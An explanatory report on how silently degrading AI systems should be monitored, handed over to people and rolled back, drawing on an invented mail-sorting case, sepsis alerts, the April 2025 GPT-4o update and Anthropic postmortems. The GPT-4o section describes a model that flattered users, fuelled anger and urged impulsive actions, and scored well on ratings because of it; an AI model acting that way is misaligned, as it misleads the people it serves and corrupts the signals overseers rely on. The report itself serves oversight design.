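# Fallback and handover procedures for AI systems that degrade without a formal trigger

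## What do degradation, fallback and handover mean, and what does a formal trigger do?

A fallback procedure sets out in advance who decides that an organisation can no longer rely on an AI system, and who or what then does the system's work. Such a procedure is easiest to write for a system that stops altogether, because the failure is obvious. An AI system can also get worse while it keeps answering, which makes it much harder to tell when to start the fallback.

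In an invented case, a city's service centre receives 1,000 written requests a day about rents, benefits and broken street lights. An AI system reads each request and sends it to one of eight teams. At launch, it sends about 40 a day to the wrong team, which the centre considers acceptable. Then the city introduces a heating allowance, residents write about it in terms the system has rarely processed, and misdirected requests rise to 150 a day over six weeks. The system still responds within a second. At first, the clerks forward the misdirected requests. Later, one clerk comes in an hour early to re-sort the whole queue by hand before anyone else sees it, though the centre's process chart still shows the AI system deciding where each request goes.

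### A system that gets worse while it keeps answering

The sorter's problem was *degradation*, a loss of correctness or reliability while the system keeps running and responding. A server crash would have caused an *outage*, a failure in which the system visibly stops responding. The cause of the degradation was *drift*, a change over time in a model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers. Because no warning appeared on the clerks' screens, it was also a *silent failure*, one that the system does not announce to the person supervising it. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of the degradation until a monitor or a person signals it. Clerks who quietly forward strays have noticed the trouble but not signalled it, so the delay at the service centre is still running in week six.

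Monitoring practice has a similar split. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, divides monitoring into six categories, based on three workshops and 87 papers. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system continues to work as intended. Operational monitoring checks whether it maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, and the sorter would pass every check of this kind. Rao and colleagues also describe the field's common terminology as nascent, so the same words may mean different things in different organisations.

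Older engineering vocabulary distinguishes these states differently. In Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a *degraded state* (2015) is a state of reduced ability in which performance is still acceptable. A *disabled state* (2024), for which "outage" is a deprecated synonym, is the state of being unable to perform as required, for any reason. These two definitions depend on whether performance is acceptable, whereas degradation and outage, as defined above, depend on whether the system responds. A sorter that misdirects 150 requests a day could therefore count as disabled in the IEC's sense even though it answers every one of them. A note in Electropedia adds that the limit of acceptable performance changes with the user's needs. For example, 150 misdirected letters about street lights are a nuisance, but the same number about evictions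 would be more serious. Someone therefore has to set the limit, because an instrument alone can't determine what is acceptable.

The centre might decide to keep the sorter for street lights and rents and have people sort the letters about benefits. The centre would then run in a *degraded mode*, in which service continues although part of the system does not work as specified. Those people are the *fallback*, the arrangement that does the work when the centre restricts the AI system or switches it off. *Handover* is the transfer of control from one controller to another, whether human or machine.

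Stopping a system is different from taking over its work. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) makes this distinction for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The user interrupts an agent by pausing or stopping it, and takes over by assuming control of the task environment or of steps in the work. A manager who only switches the sorter off has interrupted it, and the letters pile up until somebody sorts them. Some automated systems issue an alert, called a *takeover request*, to prompt a takeover, but the sorter never issued one. *Return to service* is the procedure for restoring a restricted or withdrawn system's authority.

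The handover at the service centre took place letter by letter while the official arrangement stayed the same, which makes it an *undeclared handover*.

### What a formal trigger adds

A *formal trigger* is a condition, agreed on in advance, that obliges someone, or the system, to start a fallback. For example, a rule for the sorter might require the shift lead to switch the queue to manual sorting by noon and log the change if more than ten requests in a daily sample of 100 are misdirected two days in a row. The threshold of ten is arbitrary. An alarm that staff may ignore is not a formal trigger, because it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

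A formal trigger sets when the change happens, specifies who must act, and leaves a record. The clearest worked examples come from outside AI, in the trigger action response plans that mines and industrial sites use. *Preparing a risk management and monitoring program* (2026), by the Australian state environmental regulator EPA Victoria, includes a plan for a made-up company that discharges treated water into a creek. While the water's pH stays between 6 and 9, an environmental officer checks the sensor's calibration weekly. If the pH falls to between 5 and 6, the officer verifies the reading with a backup sensor, alerts the quality officer within 24 hours and monitors daily for 14 days. If it falls below 5, the officer starts chemical dosing immediately, and the site aims to return to the alert level within 12 hours.

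Acidity rises gradually, as the sorter's errors did, and a trigger at pH 5 marks a definite event in a decline that otherwise has none. A trigger can also be set to leave time to act before a limit is breached. For a site that must keep arsenic in its discharge below 0.01 milligrams per litre, EPA Victoria suggests triggers at 75, 85 and 95 per cent of that level.

Naming who must act matters because responsibility for a gradual problem is spread across many people. All the clerks at the service centre had seen the strays, but none of them was responsible for acting on the pattern. *Principal mining hazard management plan* (2025), from Western Australia's mine-safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, gives an example with four trigger levels, from routine monitoring to immediate evacuation. It requires each plan to state what workers, supervisors and mine managers do at every level.

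People who were not there need the record to find out who was in control. Without it, if a resident complains in spring that her letter went missing for three weeks, the centre's files will show a decision by the AI system, whoever made it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists what a record should hold: which person or machine was in control, when that changed, the information behind the change, and whether the new controller really took over. A *declaration* is an explicit, recorded statement that the system is in a degraded state and that a named person or machine now holds control. If a trigger fires without a declaration, staff do not know who is sorting the mail. A manager can also make a declaration on judgement, without a trigger.

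Writers on AI have begun to propose similar arrangements. The same survey recommends specifying, for every monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and an authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats monitoring as a control function that detects when a system has left its specification and starts predefined responses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for rollback criteria tied to concrete failure thresholds. These proposals share a weakness with the creek plan, because a trigger fires only on the quantity that someone chose to measure. If the centre counted complaints instead of misdirected letters, the work of the clerk who comes in early would keep the count low, and the trigger would never fire.

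### Control over an AI system in ISO/IEC TS 8200

The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), has the most formal vocabulary for these matters. In engineering, control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting the difference. A *controller* is an "authorized human or another external agent" that does this. It works through *control points*, which are the parts of the system's interface that can be used for control, such as a function or a physical switch. A controller takes over a set of control points in a process called *engagement* and releases them in a process called *disengagement*. Together, these processes make up a *transfer of control*.

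In this model, an external agent controls the AI system. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A transfer of control does not require the new controller to intervene. If the shift lead takes over the sorter's off switch at nine o'clock, she is the controller from then on, even if she leaves the sorter running all day.

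The clerk who re-sorts the queue does what the verb "control" describes, since she compares the output with what it should be and corrects it. But nobody has authorised her, so by these definitions she is not a controller. Whether she has engaged a control point depends on whether the system includes the queue software, because the button that moves a letter to another team belongs to that software and the sorter keeps running regardless of what she does. An auditor who looked only for transfers of control between controllers would find none here.

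ISO/IEC classify a system's states in two independent ways, one of which is by safety. A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and every other state is an *unsafe state*. Uncertain states count as unsafe under these definitions, because calling a state safe is a claim about its consequences, and nobody can make that claim about a state they cannot identify. In week three, when the clerks have a bad feeling but nobody has counted anything, the sorter's state is uncertain and therefore unsafe, and waiting for firm evidence means running an unsafe system in the meantime. Taken literally, this rule is too strict for an office to follow. According to the specification, unidentified states can always exist in a system built with deep learning, because nobody can determine all of the model's possible outputs in advance. A centre that fell back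 at every uncertainty would never use its sorter, so somebody still has to decide how much uncertainty is tolerable.

A system's states can also be divided by whether it is operating as specified, and this division need not match the one between safe and unsafe states. In the text's example, a credit system wrongly predicts a repayment risk and blocks a loan, so it has failed to operate as specified without entering an unsafe state. The sorter can illustrate the reverse. Suppose its specification requires it to give every request one of eight team labels within two seconds, at all hours, and it does. The specification dates from before the heating allowance and does not cover letters for which none of the eight labels is right. People in cold flats are therefore left waiting while the system operates as specified, and a check against the specification cannot detect the problem.

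The specification also distinguishes between sufficient and necessary conditions, which makes the difference between a trigger and an alarm precise. A *sufficient* condition causes a change of state as soon as it holds. A *necessary* condition must hold for the change to happen but does not guarantee it. Many organisations have an informal necessary condition, an understanding that nobody will switch the system off unless the errors are bad. A formal trigger is a sufficient condition, so the fallback starts once the errors pass a set threshold.

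### Control, authority, ability and responsibility

By ISO/IEC's definition, a controller is one person who has both control and authorisation. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) provides the finer terms needed to describe what happens when the two separate. The paper is conceptual, with examples from prototype cars, so it offers distinctions more than findings. Control here means control over the situation (the sorting of the mail), not only over the machine.

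An actor has *control* who influences the situation so that it develops as that actor prefers. *Ability* is the means or skill to perceive, to choose an adequate action and to carry it out, and it includes resources such as time, tools and personnel. *Authority* is what an actor may do. It comes in two levels, permission to exercise a given share of control and permission to change how control is shared. *Responsibility* is a duty that someone assigns beforehand and by which others judge the actor afterwards, and what an actor feels responsible for can differ from what others will hold that actor to. In short, control is about who acts, ability about who can act well, authority about who may act, and responsibility about who answers for it. Flemisch and colleagues add a rule of consistency, which one can write as

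responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Nobody should answer for more than they may decide, and nobody should have permission to decide more than they can handle.

At launch the service centre followed this rule fairly well. The sorter had the centre's permission to sort the letters and was good enough at it, and the operations manager, who could change the arrangement, was responsible for the result. Degradation broke the rule before any clerk touched a letter, because the sorter kept its full authority while its ability shrank. The clerk who comes in early then took over in an undeclared handover, which brought control closer to ability but further from authority and responsibility. She understands the letters better than the sorter does, but she has no authority to take over the sorting or to change who does it. Her ability is also doubtful once time is counted, because an hour for 1,000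 letters leaves 3.6 seconds for each. The manager is still responsible for the process, but she would describe it wrongly if asked.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish human-initiated trades of authority from machine-initiated ones. An undeclared handover is neither, because it transfers control without authority. Inagaki and Sheridan also caution against blaming a human operator who had full authority but very little time to act, whereas the clerk has little time and no authority.

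The arrangement is also fragile. If the clerk goes on holiday for two weeks, the manager still believes the sorter works, the teams are used to a clean queue, and nobody corrects anything. Flemisch and colleagues call a similar situation between human and machine a control deficit, where each acts as if the other is in control and neither does enough.

They also distinguish actual control, which is what an objective observer would find, from notional control, which a visible marker can represent. The process chart is one such marker, and official control is control as the chart shows it. *SoK* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, similarly warns that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during incidents. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, human review under organisational pressure can become confirmation rather than scrutiny, and then the humans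 have official control while the AI system has actual control.

In practice, control can be divided, though the table below treats it as all or nothing. The service centre spent weeks somewhere between the two upper cells. A formal trigger with a declaration would have moved it from the upper left cell to the lower right in one step.

| | AI system in actual control | Humans in actual control |
|---|---|---|
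| **AI system in official control** | Automation as agreed. The sorter at launch, and also in the first weeks of drift, when its errors went through uncorrected. | Undeclared handover. The clerk re-sorts the queue and the chart stays the same. |
| **Humans in official control** | Nominal oversight. A reviewer signs off whatever the system proposes. | Declared fallback, or ordinary manual work. The shift lead has switched the queue over and logged it. |

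## How does control pass to operators when nobody declares it?

Nobody at the service centre decided that a clerk should sort the mail. An undeclared handover of this kind has five steps:

1. The quality of the AI system's output falls while the system keeps responding.
2. The people who use the output notice before any monitor registers a problem, because they read the content.
3. They compensate by correcting the output, ignoring it or redoing the work, often without telling whoever runs the system.
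4. Their corrections keep most of the errors out of the figures that managers watch, such as complaints.
5. The workaround becomes part of the job, and new staff learn it as the normal way to work.

None of the real AI cases below shows the whole sequence. They are good evidence that users notice first, but weaker evidence about what users do next, because most of the accounts describe the systems and include little about the people who worked with them. The evidence on how a workaround becomes routine comes from aviation, where the equipment was not AI.

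### Gray failure

Cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" for a fault that users notice but monitors miss. Drawing on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) argue in *Gray Failure* that engineers often design fault-tolerant systems on the too simple assumption that a component either works or has stopped. Many faulty components keep running but lose some data, slow down or run short of capacity, and they pass the checks that engineers designed for crashes.

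The definition of *gray failure* uses four terms. A *system* provides a service to an *app*, which can be a program, a person or another system. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a *reactor* starts repairs based on that information. Gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer reports it as healthy, a mismatch that Huang and colleagues call *differential observability*. The reactor does nothing as long as the observer detects no problem, even if the apps are badly affected.

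One of their examples concerns virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Some had severe network problems, caused for instance by a faulty driver. The failure detector relied on *heartbeats*, short messages confirming that a machine is running. The heartbeats took a local route that did not use the broken connection, so they kept arriving, and no repair began until a customer complained. A response-time check on the sorter can miss failures in the same way.

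Gray failure also tends to get worse. At first the system suppresses minor faults. Then users begin to suffer while the observer still finds nothing. Eventually the system may go down completely, and the observer detects the problem too. A memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up a computer's memory, follows this course. AI differs at the last stage. A leaking program eventually crashes, which settles whether something is wrong, but a sorter that sent every letter to the wrong team would still answer within a second, so a monitor of response times would never detect the problem.

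Engineers can also *mask* such faults by designing the rest of the system to cope with them. Huang and colleagues warn that operators might not replace a component whose failure is masked, so failed components can accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate. In one Azure incident, a storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned data to servers. The program kept sending it data, the server crashed, and a reboot made it look healthy again. After this had happened several times, a detector took the server out of service. That put more pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way.

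Huang and colleagues base their claim that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents on first-hand experience at Microsoft, and they publish no count to support it. In a talk seven years later, also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still attributed the major breakdowns in cloud services to such faults.

### What corrections do to the figures

At the service centre, people do the masking, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can hide. Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI system gets wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that staff catch. Then

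corrections = *e* × *c*

released errors = *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the AI system's error rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent, and staff catch 80 per cent of the errors throughout.

| Share of all cases | Before the decline | After the decline |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's errors | 5% | 15% |
| Errors that staff correct | 4% | 12% |
| Errors released | 1% | 3% |

With 1,000 cases a day, the AI system makes 100 more errors than before, but only 20 more reach the public. A manager who relies on complaints therefore sees only a fifth of the increase.

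All three rates triple, so the corrections do not hide the relative change. They do shrink the absolute change, and small changes in small rates are hard to tell from chance. Suppose a supervisor checks 100 finished cases a day, errors occur independently, and she treats three or more errors as a warning. She would get a false warning on 8 per cent of ordinary days, and after the decline she would get a warning on only 58 per cent of days. She would learn much more from the same hour of checking if she looked at 100 raw outputs, before anyone had corrected them. If she treated ten or more errors as a warning, she would get a false warning on 3 per cent of ordinary days and a warning on 94 per cent of days after the decline.

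Corrections rise from 40 to 120 a day, a large and steady signal that makes the override rate a candidate for a trigger. But somebody has to count them, and a clerk who moves letters from one queue to another before eight in the morning does not record how many were corrected.

The constant 80 per cent catch rate is the most doubtful part of the calculation. Takeover experiments would have to measure how many errors people catch when a system gives no warning, and the rate surely depends on how much time they have. Suppose the staff have time for at most 130 corrections a day. At 150 errors a day, they can make the 120 corrections needed, and 30 errors are released. At 200 errors a day, they need to make 160 corrections but can make only 130, so 70 errors are released. The AI system's errors have risen by a third, while released errors have more than doubled. Because the released errors rise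 suddenly, anyone investigating will look for a cause in that week, although the system began to decline months earlier.

Operators who compensate for a failed system by hand can run out of capacity, as happened in air traffic control. *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering*, a set of slides by Johnson from the University of Glasgow, describes a failure of the flight data system in Atlanta in June 2007. A backup in Salt Lake City could not cope with the demand. Controllers typed in flight data by hand but could not keep up with the backlog, and delays spread. Engineers needed 12 hours to diagnose the problem, and clearing the backlog took another six. Because this was a known outage in conventional software, it is evidence about the limits of compensation but not about hidden decline.

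### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model is an AI system that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score is high. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses had reported getting too many.

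In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, to find out whether the numbers matched the complaints. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but the number of alerts a day rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. At the earlier rate, 6,634 patients would have set off about 620 alerts a day, less than half the actual number.

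The nurses were therefore right about the volume of alerts. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't show whether it had degraded. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. A model that correctly flagged more sick people would also have produced more alerts. The new mix of patients may also have made the model worse. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources, and that many hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, which may not suit COVID-19.

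Nurses and doctors decided on treatment throughout, while the model monitored every patient's record and flagged those who needed a second look. If nurses had begun to ignore the alerts, the job of picking out these patients had already passed back to them without a declaration, but the study does not cover what they did with each alert. The pause ended this uncertainty by giving staff both official and actual control over spotting sepsis. Wong and colleagues mention no agreed number of alerts that obliged the university to act. The informal arrangement still worked fairly well, as nurses complained and somebody with the authority to pause the alerts did so within a month of the first COVID-19 patient.

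### What happens when staff mute the alerts

Many hospitals let clinicians silence an alert for a set time if they think it is false. This is a small handover, since the clinician then watches the patient without the model's warnings. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) estimates the possible harm from silencing alerts, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. The second version of the Epic model ran in the background during these stays, and staff did not see its scores.

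The study measures performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUC is the probability that a patient who will soon develop sepsis has a higher score than one who won't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score over the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight, and repeated this for every hour of the stay. The average AUC was 0.62. When they assumed that every alert silenced further alerts for that patient for eight hours, it fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

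Their explanation is that patients who will develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and the mute is still in effect when a later alert would have been correct. A nurse who silences a false alarm at noon with good reason may still miss the warning due at six.

The study also reports an AUC of 0.86, calculated from the highest score in each hospital stay or, for patients with sepsis, in the eight hours before onset. That figure measures something else, so the fair comparison is between 0.62 and 0.53. Even this comparison probably makes muting look worse than it is in practice. The simulation muted after every alert, including correct ones, whereas clinicians mute the alerts they believe to be false, and a clinician who has just looked at a patient may watch that patient more closely afterwards. The hospitals had also not tuned the model to their own patients. The result still shows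 that an evaluation of the model alone can miss a loss that comes from how people use it, because the model's scores were identical in both calculations.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it aimed to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes caused this, including a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check.

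Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. However, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users given the new version for comparison in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025) considered the company's choice to trust its metrics over its testers the biggest mistake of the episode.

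The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because people tend to rate a model highly when it flatters them. Unlike at the service centre, no one masked the fault by correcting the output. The flattery that made the model worse also raised its score. The testers' objection was vague, though, and a company that held back every update because someone felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on the basis of such impressions even when A/B tests look good, but its account contains no evidence yet on how well this works.

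OpenAI had both official and actual control of the model throughout, so there was no undeclared handover. Users could distrust the model's answers but could not change it. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted on judgement, and in its account it mentions no threshold that required a rollback.

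This was much faster than the six weeks at the service centre. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. They received the output directly, with no clerk to tidy it up first. In the arithmetic above, *c* was close to zero, which was bad for the users but made the decline easy to see.

### Claude in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

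Anthropic's case from the same year took much longer to resolve. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs the company's Claude models. On 5 August, a routing error began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts, which made the answers worse. On 25 August, a misconfiguration caused some models to produce the wrong characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer. At about the same time, Anthropic released a change to the code that selects each next word, which triggered a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions.

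Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become frequent and persistent. The routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again. Users' reports contradicted each other because the tool worked badly for a few of them and well for most. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

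The company's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An AI system can therefore mask some of its own degradation. A workaround had also hidden the compiler fault for eight months. Engineers added it in December 2024 for what they took to be a different problem, and removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. They weren't obviously careless, since the workaround had suppressed the compiler fault so well that nobody knew how much depended on it.

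Anthropic fixed or reversed the changes between 2 and 18 September. It also posted a public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), in which it acknowledged degraded quality and, on 12 September, announced that it had found the causes. It closed the notice on 17 September. This notice is the closest thing to a declaration in the case. Anthropic controlled the models throughout, but each customer decided what to do with a bad answer. The postmortem covers the infrastructure, not what customers did, so it is unknown how many quietly corrected Claude's work in August or stopped relying on it.

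Seven months later, Anthropic published a second account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again traced problems, this time in its programming tool, to three causes. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the tool's default level of reasoning effort to make it faster. From 26 March, a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so it became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the tool's code worse. The company had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

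Much of this repeats the events of 2025. Early complaints looked like normal variation, and at first neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problem. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most of the staff's command-line sessions. Many staff were also using a different version from the public one. In Huang's terms, the observer was testing a healthier system than the one the apps were using.

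Users could reverse the lower effort setting themselves by switching back to the higher one, and Anthropic added notices telling them so. Most users kept the lower default. A plan that relies on individual users to notice a decline and use the controls they have may therefore work for only a minority of them.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, which is one way for users to take back control, and others complained that they had begun to doubt their own work. Nolan also quotes Dave Kennedy, the head of a security firm, who warned that novice programmers would not catch the flaws in the code. If he is right, experienced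 programmers would correct many of the tool's mistakes while beginners would release code that still contained them, and the provider would learn little from either group's behaviour.

### Getting used to degraded modes

None of the AI cases lasted long enough for a workaround to become routine, but air traffic control has older equipment and a longer record. *Scaring Engineers with Degraded Modes* describes Johnson and Kilner's visits to air traffic organisations across Europe, where they watched engineers and controllers routinely keep the service going while parts of their equipment were out of order. In *Degraded Modes Safety for Operational Engineering* (2009), a brochure from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Johnson wrote, "The problem is that we get used to operating in degraded modes." In his account, staff stop asking when a broken system will be back or whether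 its data are accurate. As more services fail, they lose almost all ability to recover from the next failure.

This work draws on two accidents. On 8 October 2001, in thick fog at Linate airport in Milan, a small Cessna crossed onto the runway and an airliner struck it, then crashed into a baggage hall. The accident killed 118 people. The ground radar, runway lighting and stop lights were all ineffective, the maps did not match the markings on the ground, and another aircraft had entered the runway by mistake the day before. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided in mid-air near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. EUROCONTROL attributes the collision mainly to confusion over the cockpit collision alerts. But the controller was also working alone while a colleague took a break, the flight data system was being updated, the telephone lines were down, and the controllers' conflict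 warning system could give only audible alerts.

The brochure prints the same question beside both lists of faults: "Why did operations continue?" In each case the airport or control centre went on handling traffic as though it still had the equipment it had lost. Staff could have known about most of the faults, so these were hardly silent failures. The accidents are evidence of how people tolerate faults. People can know that a system is degraded and carry on because it was also degraded the day before and nothing happened.

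Researchers also studied these two cases because they ended in disaster. Controllers often cope with broken equipment without a disaster, and Johnson and Kilner give no figure for how much the risk rises. That makes their observations from the site visits more useful. At some centres, staff reduced traffic when a backup was unavailable, even though the main system was working normally, because they had lost their safety margin. Some organisations had written down how much traffic they could accept with which equipment. Most countries had not, and relied on their managers' experience.

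Automatic repair can make it harder for staff to know how much margin is left. Some computer systems switch to a backup without necessarily alerting staff, who may then count on a reserve that is already in use. In Johnson's account of a failure at Dublin Airport, a faulty network card flooded the network with messages and slowed the flight data system. The network's recovery mechanisms masked the symptoms, so engineers kept correcting the effects without finding the cause. Controllers could no longer see the identity and type of aircraft on their screens, and the airport had to restrict traffic.

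In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker describes how tolerance grows through what he calls *drift into failure*, in which an organisation moves slowly towards the edge of what is safe, in steps that each look reasonable. This is different from drift in a model's data. His example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after a large screw-and-nut mechanism in its tail broke. The mechanism needed regular grease, and when the manufacturer launched the aircraft type in the 1960s, it recommended lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 the airline moved to lubrication every eight months, or about 2,550 hours. Each extension was a modest change from the one before, and since no aircraft had crashed, experience seemed to support the next.

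The airline also measured wear in the nut, with a limit of 0.040 inches of play. In 1997, the last check on the aircraft found exactly 0.040 inches. The rules did not make clear whether reaching the limit meant replacing the parts immediately or letting the aircraft fly and replacing them next time. The airline returned it to service with the old parts six days later, after several shift changes and a more favourable measurement. Technicians did not have to record the wear they measured, so nobody could have plotted how fast it was growing.

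Dekker also concludes that reporting systems miss workarounds that have lasted long enough to become normal, because people report only departures from normal work. Mechanics greased the part at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck, through openings barely large enough for a hand. They did not report this as a problem because they had always done the job that way. Similarly, if the clerk at the service centre had been coming in early for two years, it would be part of her routine and she would have no reason to report it.

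Documentation alone would not have prevented this, since the airline put each longer interval in its maintenance programme and the regulator accepted the changes to the wear checks. Dekker also wrote with hindsight. Organisations routinely lengthen maintenance intervals, often with good reason, and his paper does not include those that did so without a crash. People inside an organisation can go years without being able to tell harmful drift from sensible adjustment.

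### When informal adaptation keeps a service safe

Researchers in *resilience engineering*, a school of safety research, would object to treating workarounds mainly as a danger. They think complex services stay safe largely because people adjust to situations that designers and rule-writers did not foresee. An organisation that treats every adjustment as a violation discourages the behaviour that has kept it safe, and may also hear less about its faults.

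Johnson and Kilner, who wrote about degraded modes to alarm engineers, accept much of this. They say that workarounds and improvised fixes do not threaten safety in most situations. They also list a flexible culture, one that adapts quickly when conditions change, as one of the four parts of a good safety culture. The nurses at Michigan fit this picture too. Waiting for a study of the model's accuracy would have taken the university a long time.

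*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes Lee's work on a university project to let staff without technical training ask questions about a spending log through Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The log was too large for Copilot to process, so he wrote a program that summarised the data first. He argues that such workarounds are part of how an unfinished technology comes to function in an organisation, and should not count as deviations. He also concedes that his program created an unofficial system outside the university's governance and hid both the assistant's limits and the work needed to get around them. This is one person's account of a system that never worked as planned, so it does not bear directly on systems that get worse, but it does explain why a person might reasonably build a workaround and why nobody else would know about it.

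Which view fits depends on the fault and on how much room the staff have to work around it. Improvisation is a good response to a fault that is stable and easy to recognise. If the sorter always sends letters about dog licences to the housing team, the housing team can forward them for years with little effort. Improvisation works badly when a fault is growing, because the workaround hides the signs that it is growing. It also works badly when people can't recognise an error in an individual case. A nurse, for example, can't tell from a single score that a sepsis model has become less accurate.

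Reserve capacity matters as much as the kind of fault. The controllers who accepted less traffic when their backup was out adapted informally in the safe direction, by reducing the load to match the capacity they had left. At Linate and Überlingen, the load stayed the same while the capacity to handle it shrank. The clerk's early hour is similar to those two cases. She handles the extra errors in her own time, the centre still accepts 1,000 letters a day, and the person who could reduce the load or add staff doesn't know that the reserve is gone.

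This suggests that an organisation can often leave a workaround in place as long as the person responsible for the workload knows about it. Johnson and Kilner recommend a similarly modest measure, a summary of the state of the systems for supervisors at the start of every shift, including long-running problems. This interrupts nobody's work, and it would have ended the secrecy at the service centre in the first or second week. It is less certain that staff would speak up. In Lee and colleagues' account, a manager publicly questioned Lee's job title after he declined to build an earlier project into a centrally managed system, and a senior leader imposed restrictive conditions on the staff development project and required central approval for it. Staff treated this way may well prefer to fix the next problem without telling anyone.

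## How well do people take over from a system that gives no warning?

A workaround protects a service only while people catch the system's errors, so it matters how well they notice a failure without a warning. The most direct experiments come from driving. Researchers put a person in a self-driving car, make the automation fail and record what the person does. They usually script the failure, so the results are evidence about how people behave around automation, and only indirectly about AI systems.

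The car industry uses a shared scale of automation levels, and how closely a driver should watch the road depends on the level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver can attend to something else until the car issues a takeover request. Silent failures are most relevant to Level 2, because the driver is supposed to notice what the car has missed.

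### Silent failures in cars

In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) review a decade of research on where drivers look and consider an unannounced failure the worst case. In one experiment they describe, by Victor and colleagues (2018), participants on a closed test track knew about the system's limits, had their hands on the wheel and were looking at the road. Even so, 38 per cent did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane, and over 30 per cent could not avoid hitting a stationary object.

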